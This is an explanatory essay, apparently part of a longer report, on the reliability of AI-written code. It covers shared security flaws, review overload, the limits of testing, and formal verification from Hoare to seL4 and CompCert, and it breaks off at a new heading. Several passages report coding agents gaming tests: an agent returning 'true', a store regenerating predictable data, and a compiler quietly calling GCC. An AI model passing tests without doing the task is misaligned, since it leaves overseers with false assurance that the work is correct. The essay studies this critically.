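Moltbook and the Lovable sites had nearly the same flaw, and shared flaws like this may become common if a few models write most of the world's small programs. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* found that six models tended to fail on the same tasks. None of them wrote a secure solution for 252 of the 450 tasks, compared with about 107 if each had succeeded at its actual rate but independently of the others. All six wrote secure solutions for 19 tasks, when independence would predict almost none.

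Some of the overlap arises because certain tasks are harder for both models and people, and some probably comes from shared training data. Security experts who read 120 of the failed attempts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its flaw. Models also write code in a similar style. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared functions written by three families of models with functions written by people, and found that the models' code was more repetitive and more alike.

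Human-written programs share flaws too, mainly because they use the same libraries. But when someone repairs a library, every program that uses it can install the new version. If a model has written the same mistake into 10,000 separate programs, each owner has to find and repair a slightly different copy, and an attacker who recognizes the pattern can search for all of them. However, a company like Lovable can prevent a common mistake in all future sites by changing its tool's defaults. Using a second model also helps somewhat. At least one of the six models wrote a secure solution for 198 of the 450 tasks, compared with 113 for the best model alone.

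Invented package names are a shared mistake that attackers can prepare for. Programs often rely on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that anyone can publish in a public registry. Models sometimes generate code that requires a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails and somebody notices. But if an attacker has registered the invented name first, the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code.

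This attack works only if models invent the same package names repeatedly, and older models did. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. The share of named packages that didn't exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated a sample of the requests ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time. Current models probably invent fewer names, and an agent can look a package up before installing it. But a lookup shows only that the package exists, and it will exist if an attacker has already published one under the invented name.

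### Compared with code that people write

Improta and colleagues made the largest direct comparison of human and model code, with 787,562 pairs of functions. They took human-written functions from open-source projects and had models write each one from only its short description. In Python and Java, scanning tools found more security problems, and more severe ones, in the models' code than in the human code. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand, the models' code had fewer severe memory problems. Most of the models are now old. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to them, because many of the human functions had been corrected over years, and their authors knew far more about the project than the descriptions contained.

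*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026), by contrast, found that AI-written code in real projects set off fewer scanner warnings than similar human-written code, 10.04 per 1,000 lines compared with 13.56. The two had about the same rate of high-risk warnings, and the AI-written code contained fewer passwords and secret keys. But in C, the AI-written code had more warnings than the human code, while Improta and colleagues found roughly the reverse for severe memory problems. The studies counted different things, and developers may have corrected some of the AI-written code before adding it to their projects. Together, the studies give little reason to think that AI-written functions are always worse, or always better, than human ones.

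A low rate of weaknesses per file can also be compatible with a high rate per application. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study of 7,703 AI-written files on GitHub, in which 12.1% of the files contained a detectable weakness. If each file had a 12.1% chance of containing a weakness, independently of the others, an application of 20 files would have a 92% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.879^20), which is close to the figure of 91% for whole applications. The median application in Deng and colleagues' collection had 100 files.

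A fair test for whole applications would give people and agents the same request and audit both results in the same way. *SecureVibeBench*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, comes closer to this than most, with 105 C and C++ tasks that recreate situations in which human developers introduced a flaw. But the tasks were selected because the developers had failed them, so an agent's score measures only how often it avoids those developers' mistakes. The benchmark doesn't test how often people would avoid the mistakes that agents make.

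The booking page should also be compared with the clinic manager's realistic alternatives. These were a telephone and a paper diary, or a ready-made booking service that thousands of clinics already use and whose maker has had years to find the obvious security holes. The manager probably wouldn't have hired an experienced security engineer to build the page. An agent-written page could be as secure as the average human-written one and still be a worse choice than the ready-made service.

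## Can code review and testing catch the errors?

Review and testing catch many errors, but AI agents now write code faster than people can read it, and tests check only what somebody thought to test. Testing works best when an older program can supply the correct outputs. AI reviewers are cheap and help somewhat, though the best one in a November 2026 experiment accepted 45% of the faulty changes it reviewed.

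### Reading takes longer than writing

Programmers usually submit their work as a *pull request*, a set of changes that someone else can read before it is merged into the program. Review takes time even when the change is good. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that programmers at Google spend an average of about 60 minutes on each of their changes between sending it for review and submitting it, not counting the reviewer's time. At that rate, the 27 sets of changes that Cherny submitted in one day would have taken him 27 hours.

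*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

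Because the total number of changes had tripled, reviewers still commented on about two-thirds more changes than before. But the number of changes that went through without a human comment grew about fourfold, and the typical change was also longer.

The company's software didn't obviously get worse. The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues acknowledge that this is a coarse measure, because people revert a faulty change only if they notice the fault. For example, a page that lets strangers read medical complaints could run for months before anyone reverted the change that caused it.

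Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) reports much more alarming results from data on 22,000 developers. As teams went from their lowest to their highest use of AI, the median time a change spent in review rose by 441.5%, merges without any review rose by 31.3%, and production incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. Faros sells software for monitoring engineering teams, and some of its figures are hard to reconcile. Incidents per month rose by only 57.9%. If both incident figures described the same teams, those teams would have merged less than half as many changes as before, yet Faros found that merges per developer rose by 16.2%. The figures probably come from different groups of companies, so the 242.7% is weak evidence about how much AI raises the risk of each change.

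In open-source projects, a simple count of reviews can mislead. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub got no review. But in projects with both AI-written and human-written changes, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of their comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

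Review coverage may also be improving. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of AI-written changes with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human-written changes. But *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that, among contributors without special rights over a project, 63.6% of AI-written changes got an outside review, compared with 82.7% of human-written ones.

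### What developers say, and what they do

The most quoted survey comes from Sonar (2026), which sells code review tools. Of the more than 1,100 developers it asked about AI-generated code, 96% did not fully trust it to be correct, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it (recording it in the project's history). Sonar's headline, "Only 48% Verify It", overstates this finding, because the 48% excludes developers who usually check but don't always. The 96% is also less surprising than it looks, since few experienced programmers would fully trust anyone's code. Because Sonar published the results in early January, many of the answers probably describe models from before November 2025.

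Reviewers say they hold AI-written code to a higher standard. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about changes written by people and by AI. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. For AI-written changes, they also relied less on how much of the code the tests covered, and 55.2% accepted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones.

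That kind of reasoning takes effort and gets harder as changes get larger. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex. So even a reviewer who intends to be strict may approve a large change that contains errors.

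A recorded approval can also hide how little a person checked. At the financial start-up in *Who Approved This?* (2026), agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews that engineers then posted under their own names. One engineer approved two changes on condition that a wrong figure be fixed first. The platform recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. The same engineer noticed a test that had passed in the automatic check but failed three times out of five on a local machine. If the test's true failure rate is 60%, a single run will pass 40% of the time.

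### What a passed test establishes

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in ordinary use, and a tester draws n inputs at random from the same range. The chance that every test passes is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If p is larger than about 3/n, this chance is below 5%, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. So after n tests with no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

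After 3,000 passes, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in a thousand, so a service used a million times a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. The real number might be zero, but the tests can't establish that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three million passes in a row, and the tester would have to know the right result for each. If a test fails and the agent repairs the program, the count starts again because the earlier passes were for a different program.

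The rule also applies only to inputs like the ones in the tests. If 3,000 simulated patients each open their own appointment on the clinic's page, every test may pass even if an attacker can read another patient's appointment by changing the booking number in the web address. The failure rate for that input is 100%, and the attacker will keep choosing it. Tests that run one booking after another also don't show what happens when two patients book at the same time.

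### When the same model writes the tests

Someone has to specify the right answer for each test, and often that is the agent that wrote the code. If the agent takes Lahiri's request to remove duplicates to mean keeping one copy of each number, its tests will probably check for that too. A user who wanted every repeated number dropped will then be told that all tests passed, and adding more tests based on the same reading won't reveal the mistake. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura makes the general point that testing finds nothing when the tests and the code share the same wrong assumptions.

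Tests like these can still catch slips, where the code doesn't match the model's reading of the request, but they can't detect a misreading. Suppose a model misreads one request in ten. Its own tests will catch none of those errors. If a second model writes the tests and also misreads one request in ten, independently of the first, both will be wrong only once in a hundred requests. But Zhu and colleagues found that different agents tend to make the same default choices, so the real figure is probably between one and ten in a hundred. A person who supplies even a few expected results gives the tests information that the model didn't have.

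### Passing the tests without doing the task

A program can also pass a fixed set of tests without doing its job. If the tests for a sorting function use five lists, a program that just stores the five sorted lists will pass. StrongDM's agent did something similar when it wrote code that just returned "true". So did the agent whose key-value store regenerated predictable data instead of storing it.

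De Moura makes a similar accusation about hard-coded values in Anthropic's C compiler, which he predicts "will not generalize". Anthropic's own account, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, partly supports him. In it, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote the compiler in early 2026, over nearly 2,000 sessions. He spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback the agents received, and he warns that the checker has to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem".

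The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites and could build Linux and several large databases. These builds aren't quite independent evidence that it generalizes, because the agents had worked on Linux and some of the other programs until they compiled. Carlini also reports that starting Linux on ordinary PC processors required a piece of code no larger than 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's version came to over 60. For that step, it calls GCC, an established compiler that people wrote. Carlini describes this as cheating, and someone who only watched Linux start wouldn't notice it.

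Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang, discussed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) after reading it. He called the compiler a milestone, comparable to what a strong team of undergraduates might build, but thought that several design choices were aimed at passing tests. The compiler apparently didn't read the system's header files, which describe the functions an operating system offers to programs, and instead had the parts its tests needed built in. This is probably the hard-coding that de Moura had in mind. It is a shortcut, but not the same as storing the answers to the tests.

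Regehr (2026) tested whether the compiler generalizes. His research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that find compiler errors by generating random C programs. A public bug report had shown that the compiler silently produced wrong results for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs, which supports de Moura's criticism. Regehr ran YARPGen, cut each failing program down to a few lines, and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to repair the compiler. After 11 repairs, YARPGen found no more errors in about 200,000 programs. Csmith also found none in about 200,000 other programs, even though none of the repairs had been based on Csmith programs.

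By the 3/n rule, the repaired compiler's error rate on programs like these is below about one in 67,000. If the agents had fitted the compiler closely to its original tests, 11 repairs would hardly have been enough to bring the rate this low. So de Moura was right that the tests had missed basic errors, but too pessimistic about how deep the problem went. But the random programs use only part of the C language, and Regehr has no doubt that more errors remain in how the compiler handles the rest.

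### When an older program supplies the answers

Nobody had to work out the right result for each of those 400,000 programs. YARPGen can predict what its programs should print. Csmith can't, so the tester compiles each program with two compilers and looks for differences, using the older compiler's results as the reference.

Carlini used GCC in a similar way when all 16 agents got stuck on the same error in Linux. A script compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If Linux ran, the fault wasn't in the files compiled with the new compiler. If it didn't, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, until it had narrowed down the fault. Each agent could then work on a different error.

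Hobbyists who used AI in 2026 to rebuild the source code of commercial video games had the same advantage. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that this work suits agents because a computer can check the result against the original game. The same should be true of most jobs in which an agent translates a program into another language or replaces an old system with one that must behave identically.

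A new program checked against an older one will copy the older one's mistakes. The comparison also fails where the right answer is undefined. One of Regehr's shortened programs did something for which the C standard allows any result, so two correct compilers could disagree. Codex tried to "fix" the new compiler anyway and went badly wrong, so Regehr had to discard its work.

If the clinic were replacing an old booking system, an agent could run last year's bookings through both systems and list the differences. But a manager replacing a paper diary has nothing to compare the new page with.

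### AI reviewers

If people can't read all the code, a second model can review it for a few cents. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, using 90 changes that agents had written for Django, the website toolkit. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests, which people had screened for fairness. The researchers judged 55 of them wrong, based on stricter tests and the official repairs. Three Claude models reviewed every change at different effort settings. They could run the code and write their own tests, but couldn't see the stricter tests or the official repairs.

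| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong changes accepted (of 55) | Correct changes rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 | $0.008 |

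Of every 1,000 Django changes that pass the benchmark, 167 are wrong by the stricter tests. Opus 5.5, reviewing at high effort, would stop about 91 of these and let 76 through, and would also reject about 48 correct changes. The share of accepted changes that are correct would rise from 83.3% to 91.2%. That improvement is well worth twelve cents a change, but the errors that get through would still be a concern.

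Asking the same reviewer again probably adds little. When Opus 5.5 reviewed 20 of the changes a second time at high effort, it gave the same verdict on each as it had the first time. *Beyond Code Generation* raises the question of what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it. The experiment doesn't answer that question, because the changes came from many different agents and the researchers didn't test whether models are more lenient towards their own code.

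The 45% may overstate how poor the reviewers are. A model that read the original requests judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the request didn't require what the stricter test checks. Some of the reviewers' apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable readings of an underspecified request. A better reviewer can't settle those cases, because someone first has to decide what the program should do. Without those 32, only 23 wrong changes remain, too few to establish that more effort helps. Shen and another researcher work for a company whose product uses AI reviewers, so they had little reason to make the results look bad.

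### Can anyone maintain code that nobody has read?

Programs need changes for as long as people use them. Michael Truell, head of the coding company Cursor, warns that building a large program without looking at the code creates a "shaky foundation", according to The AI Economy's *Vibe Coding Is Here to Stay, but Human Oversight Remains Critical*. Some researchers call the gradual loss of understanding of a program "cognitive debt".

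So far, studies have found less damage than this suggests. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared changes by five coding agents with human ones in popular open-source projects, and found that the agents' changes needed no more follow-up work per line. But the agents differed widely. The odds that someone later reverted a change were half as high for the best agent as for humans, and about 30% higher for the worst. These projects have experienced maintainers, who may also have given the agents small, well-defined tasks. He and colleagues cite mixed results from elsewhere. One study found that people rewrite agents' code more often, while a controlled experiment found that code written with AI was no harder for other developers to change later.

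The C compiler is a more direct test, because hardly anyone had read its code. Codex repaired it given only small failing examples. Regehr says he doesn't know whether the repairs are good in any sense beyond seeming to work, and doesn't care to find out. But Carlini found that late in the project, the agents' new features often broke old ones. Even after adding an automatic check meant to block such changes, he couldn't remove several of the compiler's limitations. Newer models would probably get further. Both cases suggest that agents can maintain unread code as long as tests catch what the agents break, but a compiler has far better tests than most programs.

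Agents also seem to help less with older code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which could be chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the reason. Coding agents became reliable only in late 2025, so almost nobody has kept a large program whose code nobody has read running for more than about a year.

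Lost knowledge of what the program was meant to do may be harder to recover than the code is to repair. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written changes. If the clinic manager leaves, a successor can ask an agent what the booking page does when a patient cancels late, and the agent can find the answer in the code. But if nobody wrote down what the clinic wanted, the successor can't tell from the code whether that behaviour was a decision or a guess.

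## How is a program derived from a formal specification, and what has that cost?

A programmer can start from an exact statement of the result the program must produce and work backwards to the code, proving each step. This takes minutes for a few lines of code, but large programs take much more work. Without help from AI, researchers spent about 20 person-years on the proof for an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines.

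### Conditions before, after and during

*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, a 1969 paper by the computer scientist Tony Hoare, set out rules for proving things about programs. Hoare credited most of the idea to Robert Floyd, who had worked with flowcharts. *How can we reason about software* (Leroy, 2021) traces it back to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing.

Hoare wrote P {Q} R to mean that if condition P is true before program Q starts, condition R will be true when it finishes. P is the precondition and R is the postcondition. His rule for assignments works backwards from the postcondition. If a program sets x to some expression, the precondition is the postcondition with every x replaced by that expression. For example, suppose r ≥ 0 must be true after the program replaces r with r − b. Then r − b ≥ 0 must be true before, which is the same as r ≥ b.

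Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, used this kind of reasoning to find programs as well as check them. One of his examples sets m to the larger of x and y. The postcondition is that m equals x or y, and that m ≥ x and m ≥ y. The obvious first try is to set m to x. This satisfies every condition except m ≥ y, which becomes x ≥ y, so the assignment is correct whenever x ≥ y. Similarly, setting m to y is correct whenever y ≥ x. At least one of these conditions is always true, so the two assignments, each used only when its condition holds, form a complete program that the derivation has already proved correct.

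Loops are harder, because the number of repetitions varies. The programmer has to find a *loop invariant*, a condition that is true when the loop starts and is still true after each pass. To show that the loop stops, the programmer also needs a whole number that gets smaller on every pass but can't go below zero. Dijkstra thought that choosing the invariant and this number was the part of the work that takes "invention".

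### Deriving a program for division

Suppose a and b are whole numbers with a ≥ 0 and b > 0, and we want the quotient q and remainder r when a is divided by b. The postcondition is

a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b

The program can start by setting q to 0 and r to a, which satisfies every part of the specification except possibly r < b. So we take the other parts, a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0, as the invariant, and repeat the loop while r ≥ b.

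Each pass has to make r smaller without breaking the equation. Adding 1 to q makes q·b larger by b, so r must go down by b. That gives the whole program:

```
q := 0;  r := a
while r ≥ b:
    r := r − b;  q := q + 1
```

The proof has four steps:

1. The invariant is true at the start, because a = 0·b + a, and r = a ≥ 0 by the precondition.
2. Each pass keeps it true. The new values are q + 1 and r − b, and (q + 1)·b + (r − b) = q·b + r = a. The loop makes a pass only if r ≥ b, so r − b ≥ 0.
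3. When the loop stops, r < b. The invariant is still true, and together they are the postcondition.
4. The loop does stop. Since b is at least 1, r gets smaller on every pass, and it never goes below 0.

With a = 17 and b = 5, the program makes three passes.

| Passes completed | q | r | q·5 + r | Is r ≥ 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 | Yes |
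| 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 | No, so it stops |

The fourth column never changes, because the equation is part of the invariant. The proof also makes it easy to rule out overflow, the problem with Rich and Waters's octal function. Neither q nor r ever exceeds a, so if the computer can store a, it can store them too.

Hoare used this same program as his example. His formal proof takes twelve lines, and he called such proofs "excessively tedious". It doesn't show that the program stops, and when b is 0, the program subtracts 0 forever. Hoare's theorem is still true in that case, because it only applies if the program finishes. Dijkstra's version also requires the program to finish, so the precondition must include b > 0.

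### Compared with "divide a by b"

Someone could ask for the same program by typing "divide a by b". For 17 and 5, the answer might be 3, 3.4, or 3 with a remainder of 2. For −17 and 5, Python's whole-number division gives −4 with a remainder of 3, while C gives −3 with a remainder of −2. Both results satisfy a = q·b + r. If b is 0, the program might stop with an error, return a special value or run forever.

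The formal specification settles the first question and excludes the other two cases. Excluding a case leaves open what should happen in it, but makes that question hard to overlook. The proof of any larger program that uses this one has to show that b is never 0 at that point. If b could be 0, the proof fails and somebody has to decide what to do.

Small omissions matter in a formal specification too. Without "r < b", a program could meet the specification by setting q to 0 and r to a. Adding that condition leaves only one possible answer, because the remainders of any two answers would differ by a multiple of b, and two numbers from 0 to b − 1 can differ by a multiple of b only if they are equal.

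A formal specification may not be worth writing for a program this simple, because it is nearly as long as the program, and a model would probably guess the program correctly from the surrounding code. This fits Tratt's view that a complete specification is at least as hard to write as the program. But this program is very slow, since dividing a billion by 1 takes a billion subtractions. A fast division method has many more steps and chances for error, yet the same one-line specification covers it. So a specification saves the most work when the result is simple to state and the method is complicated.

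### Proving a program that already exists

In the derivation, the loop's test came from the specification. People can also write the program first and look for a proof afterwards. If somebody had written the division program with "while r > b", it would still give the right answer for 17 and 5, but for 15 and 5 it would stop too early, with a quotient of 2 and a remainder of 5.

A tester would find this error only by trying an exact multiple of b. Someone attempting a proof would find it without choosing any numbers, because r could still equal b when the loop stops, so step 3 fails. But they would first have to work out the invariant from the code, which gets difficult in a large program. A failed proof doesn't always mean the program is wrong, because the specification may be wrong or the person may not have found the right argument yet.

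*Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, by Adam Chlipala, favors methods that combine writing and proving. Dijkstra was more cautious about his own method, saying that he wasn't suggesting all programs should be developed this way and that it "just gives us another handle".

### SQL already works somewhat like this

Programmers use one language every day in which they mostly state what they want and a machine chooses how to get it. SQL is the standard language for asking questions of a database. If the clinic keeps its appointments in a table, a receptionist's screen could list Dr Lee's patients for one day with the query

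```
SELECT patient FROM bookings
WHERE doctor = 'Lee' AND day = '2026-12-07'
```

The database engine, which stores the tables and answers queries, can find Dr Lee's bookings by reading every booking or by using an index, which works like the one at the back of a book. It can also return the patients in any order, since the query doesn't specify one. Chlipala uses SQL to illustrate two ways a specification usually differs from a program. A specification describes the result without the method, and it often leaves some choices open on purpose.

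Like an SQL query, the clinic manager's request for a booking page left a lot of freedom. But someone who writes an SQL query can work out exactly which answers it allows, while the manager couldn't list the programs the request allowed and wouldn't have accepted many of them.

Chlipala thinks more programming should become like SQL. Programmers save their queries but not the engine's plans for answering them, because the engine can make new ones. He argues that with precise enough specifications, most code could be discarded and regenerated like those plans. *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* predicts this kind of regeneration.

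SQL also shows how far current practice is from that. Programmers often spend a lot of time speeding up slow queries by adding indexes or studying the engine's plans, and queries don't normally state how fast the answer must be. SQL is narrow, like the other tools that succeeded in the 1980s, and is designed for questions about tables.

### Refinement, from Wirth to Fiat

In 1971 Niklaus Wirth described *stepwise refinement*. The programmer starts with a short statement of the task and replaces each part with something more detailed, until a computer can carry out every part. Wirth's steps relied mainly on the programmer's judgment. Later researchers defined refinement exactly, so that a machine could check each step.

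Delaware, Pit-Claudel and colleagues, in *Fiat*, published a system of this kind in 2015. Fiat runs inside Coq (now called Rocq), a *proof assistant*, which is software for writing proofs and checking them. In Fiat, a specification is the set of results that would be acceptable. A step is a valid refinement if it removes possible results without adding any:

S ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ … ⊇ the final program's results

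If every step is valid, the final program can only produce results that the original specification allowed.

One of their examples is an online bookshop with a table of books and a table of orders. The programmer writes the specification in a notation similar to SQL and chooses an index for each table. Fiat then derives the code. For a request for all the titles by one author, it goes through roughly these stages:

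1. The specification allows any list containing exactly that author's titles, in any order.
2. Fiat replaces the table with the contents of the index. The program would now go through every book and keep those by the author.
3. Fiat replaces the search through every book with a direct lookup of the author's name.
4. Fiat settles on the order in which the lookup returns the books.

Coq checks each replacement. The resulting program was fast enough for a small shop. With 10,000 books and 100,000 orders, it answered about 350,000 requests for an author's titles per second on an ordinary desktop processor.

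The bookshop's specification also had a gap. Every order must refer to a book in the first table, but Delaware and colleagues deliberately did not say what should happen if somebody orders a book that isn't there. Fiat's program refuses the order, but the specification would also have allowed a program that deleted every existing order in response, since an empty order table breaks no rule. A machine that derives programs with proofs still has to fill such gaps, and the result here was acceptable because people had given it sensible rules for filling them.

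Fiat could derive programs like this automatically if they had at most two tables. Delaware, Suriyakarn and Chlipala later extended it to choose the data structures as well, in *Extensible Data-Representation Selection for Correct-by-Construction Program Derivation*. But it never became an everyday tool. According to the project's description, mit-plv's *Fiat*, the library is now "mostly unmaintained" and the part for SQL-like programs no longer builds. Research software often ends up like this once its creators move on, so this is weak evidence against the idea, but it does mean that programmers couldn't simply have used Fiat for their own projects.

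### What seL4 cost

In the best-known proofs of large programs, people instead wrote both the program and the proof. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so an error in it can undermine every other program on the machine. Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group behind seL4, reports that it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code at the time of the original proof. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, leaving out the assembly and the code that starts the machine.

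The researchers proved that this C code does what a more abstract specification requires, whatever requests other programs make. The proof also rules out many common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. It is 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked all of it.

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) puts the proof effort at 20 person-years, or half a person-day for every line of C, with 23 lines of proof per line. Other accounts give 25 person-years because they include designing and writing the kernel. According to slides by Heiser (2009), one of the project's leaders, the design took two person-years and the first version in C then took two weeks. The slides give 12 person-years for the proof of the kernel and another 10 for developing the methods and tools for it.

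Heiser estimated that proving a similar kernel would take only 6 person-years, because the tools now existed, and that developing one without a proof would take 4 to 6 person-years. He also compared the project's $6 million with $87 million for a high-level security certification. The $87 million is exactly $10,000 per line of C, so it looks like a rule of thumb rather than a quote for this kernel.

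According to Heiser, testing found 16 bugs, while the verification found 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification itself. The comparison is unfair to testing, since the team spent only two months on testing and debugging. But the errors in the specification are notable, because a proof normally assumes the specification is correct. The researchers apparently found many of these while trying to make the specification, design and code fit together.

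In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe later extensions of the seL4 proof, which show that the machine code matches the C code and that the kernel enforces its rules about which programs may access what. seL4's *Verification* page also lists a proof that information can't leak between programs that should be separate, a kind of security property that coding agents often miss.

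### CompCert and the search for its errors

A proof about C code is less useful if the compiler translates the code wrongly. Xavier Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, which translates a large part of the C language into code for ordinary processors. Leroy and his colleagues used Coq both to write the compiler and to prove it correct, so the program and proof were more closely connected than in seL4, though people still had to devise both.

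CompCert's main theorem is that if the compiler accepts a program, the compiled version behaves only in ways that the original program allows. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy this theorem. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reports that CompCert took 50,000 lines of Coq and four person-years. That is 12,500 lines per person-year, not far from seL4's 10,000, although CompCert's total includes the compiler itself.

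CompCert provides unusually good evidence that proofs work in practice, because outsiders tried hard to find errors in it. In a study published in 2011, Regehr's research group ran random C programs generated by Csmith through eleven compilers, including CompCert, and found errors in all of them. The wrong translations they traced to CompCert's own code were in its front end, which nobody had proved correct. In one case, a comparison that should have given 1 gave 0. The developers then extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

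The parts with a proof did much better. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs*, a 2019 post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, quotes the researchers' conclusion that CompCert had no errors in its "middle end", the stages that rearrange and speed up a program, while every other compiler tested did. After about six years of processor time, CompCert's latest version at the time was the only compiler for which Csmith couldn't find a wrong translation. Regehr later tested CompCert again and wrote that confidence in it also depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and of the processor are right. A 2026 experiment, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had a similar result. It tested a compression program written and proved by AI agents, and found errors only outside the proved part.

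Regehr's repairs to Anthropic's C compiler showed that testing can also make a compiler very reliable, at least for programs like the ones in the tests. CompCert's proof covers every program that CompCert accepts, including kinds that Csmith never generates.

Proofs took somewhat less work after seL4. *Formal Verification, Casually Explained*, a 2018 essay, describes Microsoft's Ironclad project, which built a complete set of verified software, from the operating system up to applications. Ironclad needed about five lines of proof and specification per line of code, compared with seL4's 23. Even so, an informal estimate put its cost at ten times that of ordinary software, which few buyers would pay for something like a booking page.

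### Who reads a proof of 3,500 pages?

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs about programs would never be as important to software as proofs are to mathematics. Mathematicians trust a theorem only after colleagues have read its proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used it in their own work. Koenig (2014), in *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*, quotes their remark that only a "tiny fraction" of the theorems published each year come to be widely understood and believed. A proof about a program is long and dull, so hardly anyone would read it, and its errors would survive.

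Machine checking is a strong reply to this part of the argument. Nobody has to read all 3,500 pages of the seL4 proof, because Isabelle checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. People need to examine the checker instead, which is worthwhile because many unrelated proofs depend on it. A checker can have faults, but it doesn't tire as a human reader does. It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof, which is why Kleppmann considers writing proofs a good job for AI.

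Machine checking doesn't answer some of the 1979 paper's other arguments, including that programs keep changing and that a small change to a program can require a large change to its proof. seL4's developers found that this depends on the change. Updating the proof took less than a week when they added a simple new function. Adding a new kind of temporary permission changed under 5% of the code but took another person-year of proof work, because many earlier steps in the proof had relied on permissions working differently.

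Another argument was that real programs are very hard to specify. DeMillo and colleagues began an earlier version of the paper with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser. He asked how someone who replaces a vague intuitive feeling with a precise definition can show that the two are the same. Rosser was writing about logic, but the clinic manager would face the same problem with formal rules for the booking page.

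The paper was fiercely disputed. In *A Polemical Overreach* (2019), its co-author Lipton recalls that a colleague of an editor who was reprinting the paper accused it of polemical overreach. Leslie Lamport, a leading researcher on program correctness, says in a comment on his 1979 reply, *Letter to the Editor*, that the paper made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. He thought it had compared sensible engineering with the most naive view of verification, though he admitted that quite a few people held that view.

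Hoare later gave up some of his early claims as well. In 1969 he expected the practical advantages of proof to outweigh its difficulties eventually, and he presented it as a replacement for testing. In *Retrospective* (Hoare, 2009), he called setting proof against testing his "basic mistake". He had also expected fatal accidents to persuade companies to use proofs, but they usually responded with more testing. Companies finally became interested in proofs because of attacks by hackers, who look for flaws that no reasonable set of tests would find.

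Hoare had come to think that tests work largely because they "test the programmer, not the program". Programmers who are caught making many mistakes either become more careful or leave the profession, so those who remain do good work even where nobody tests it. But coding agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task, as StrongDM's agent did. A passed test is therefore probably weaker evidence about the rest of an agent's program than it was for the programmers Hoare described.

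## Can AI write the proof along with the program?

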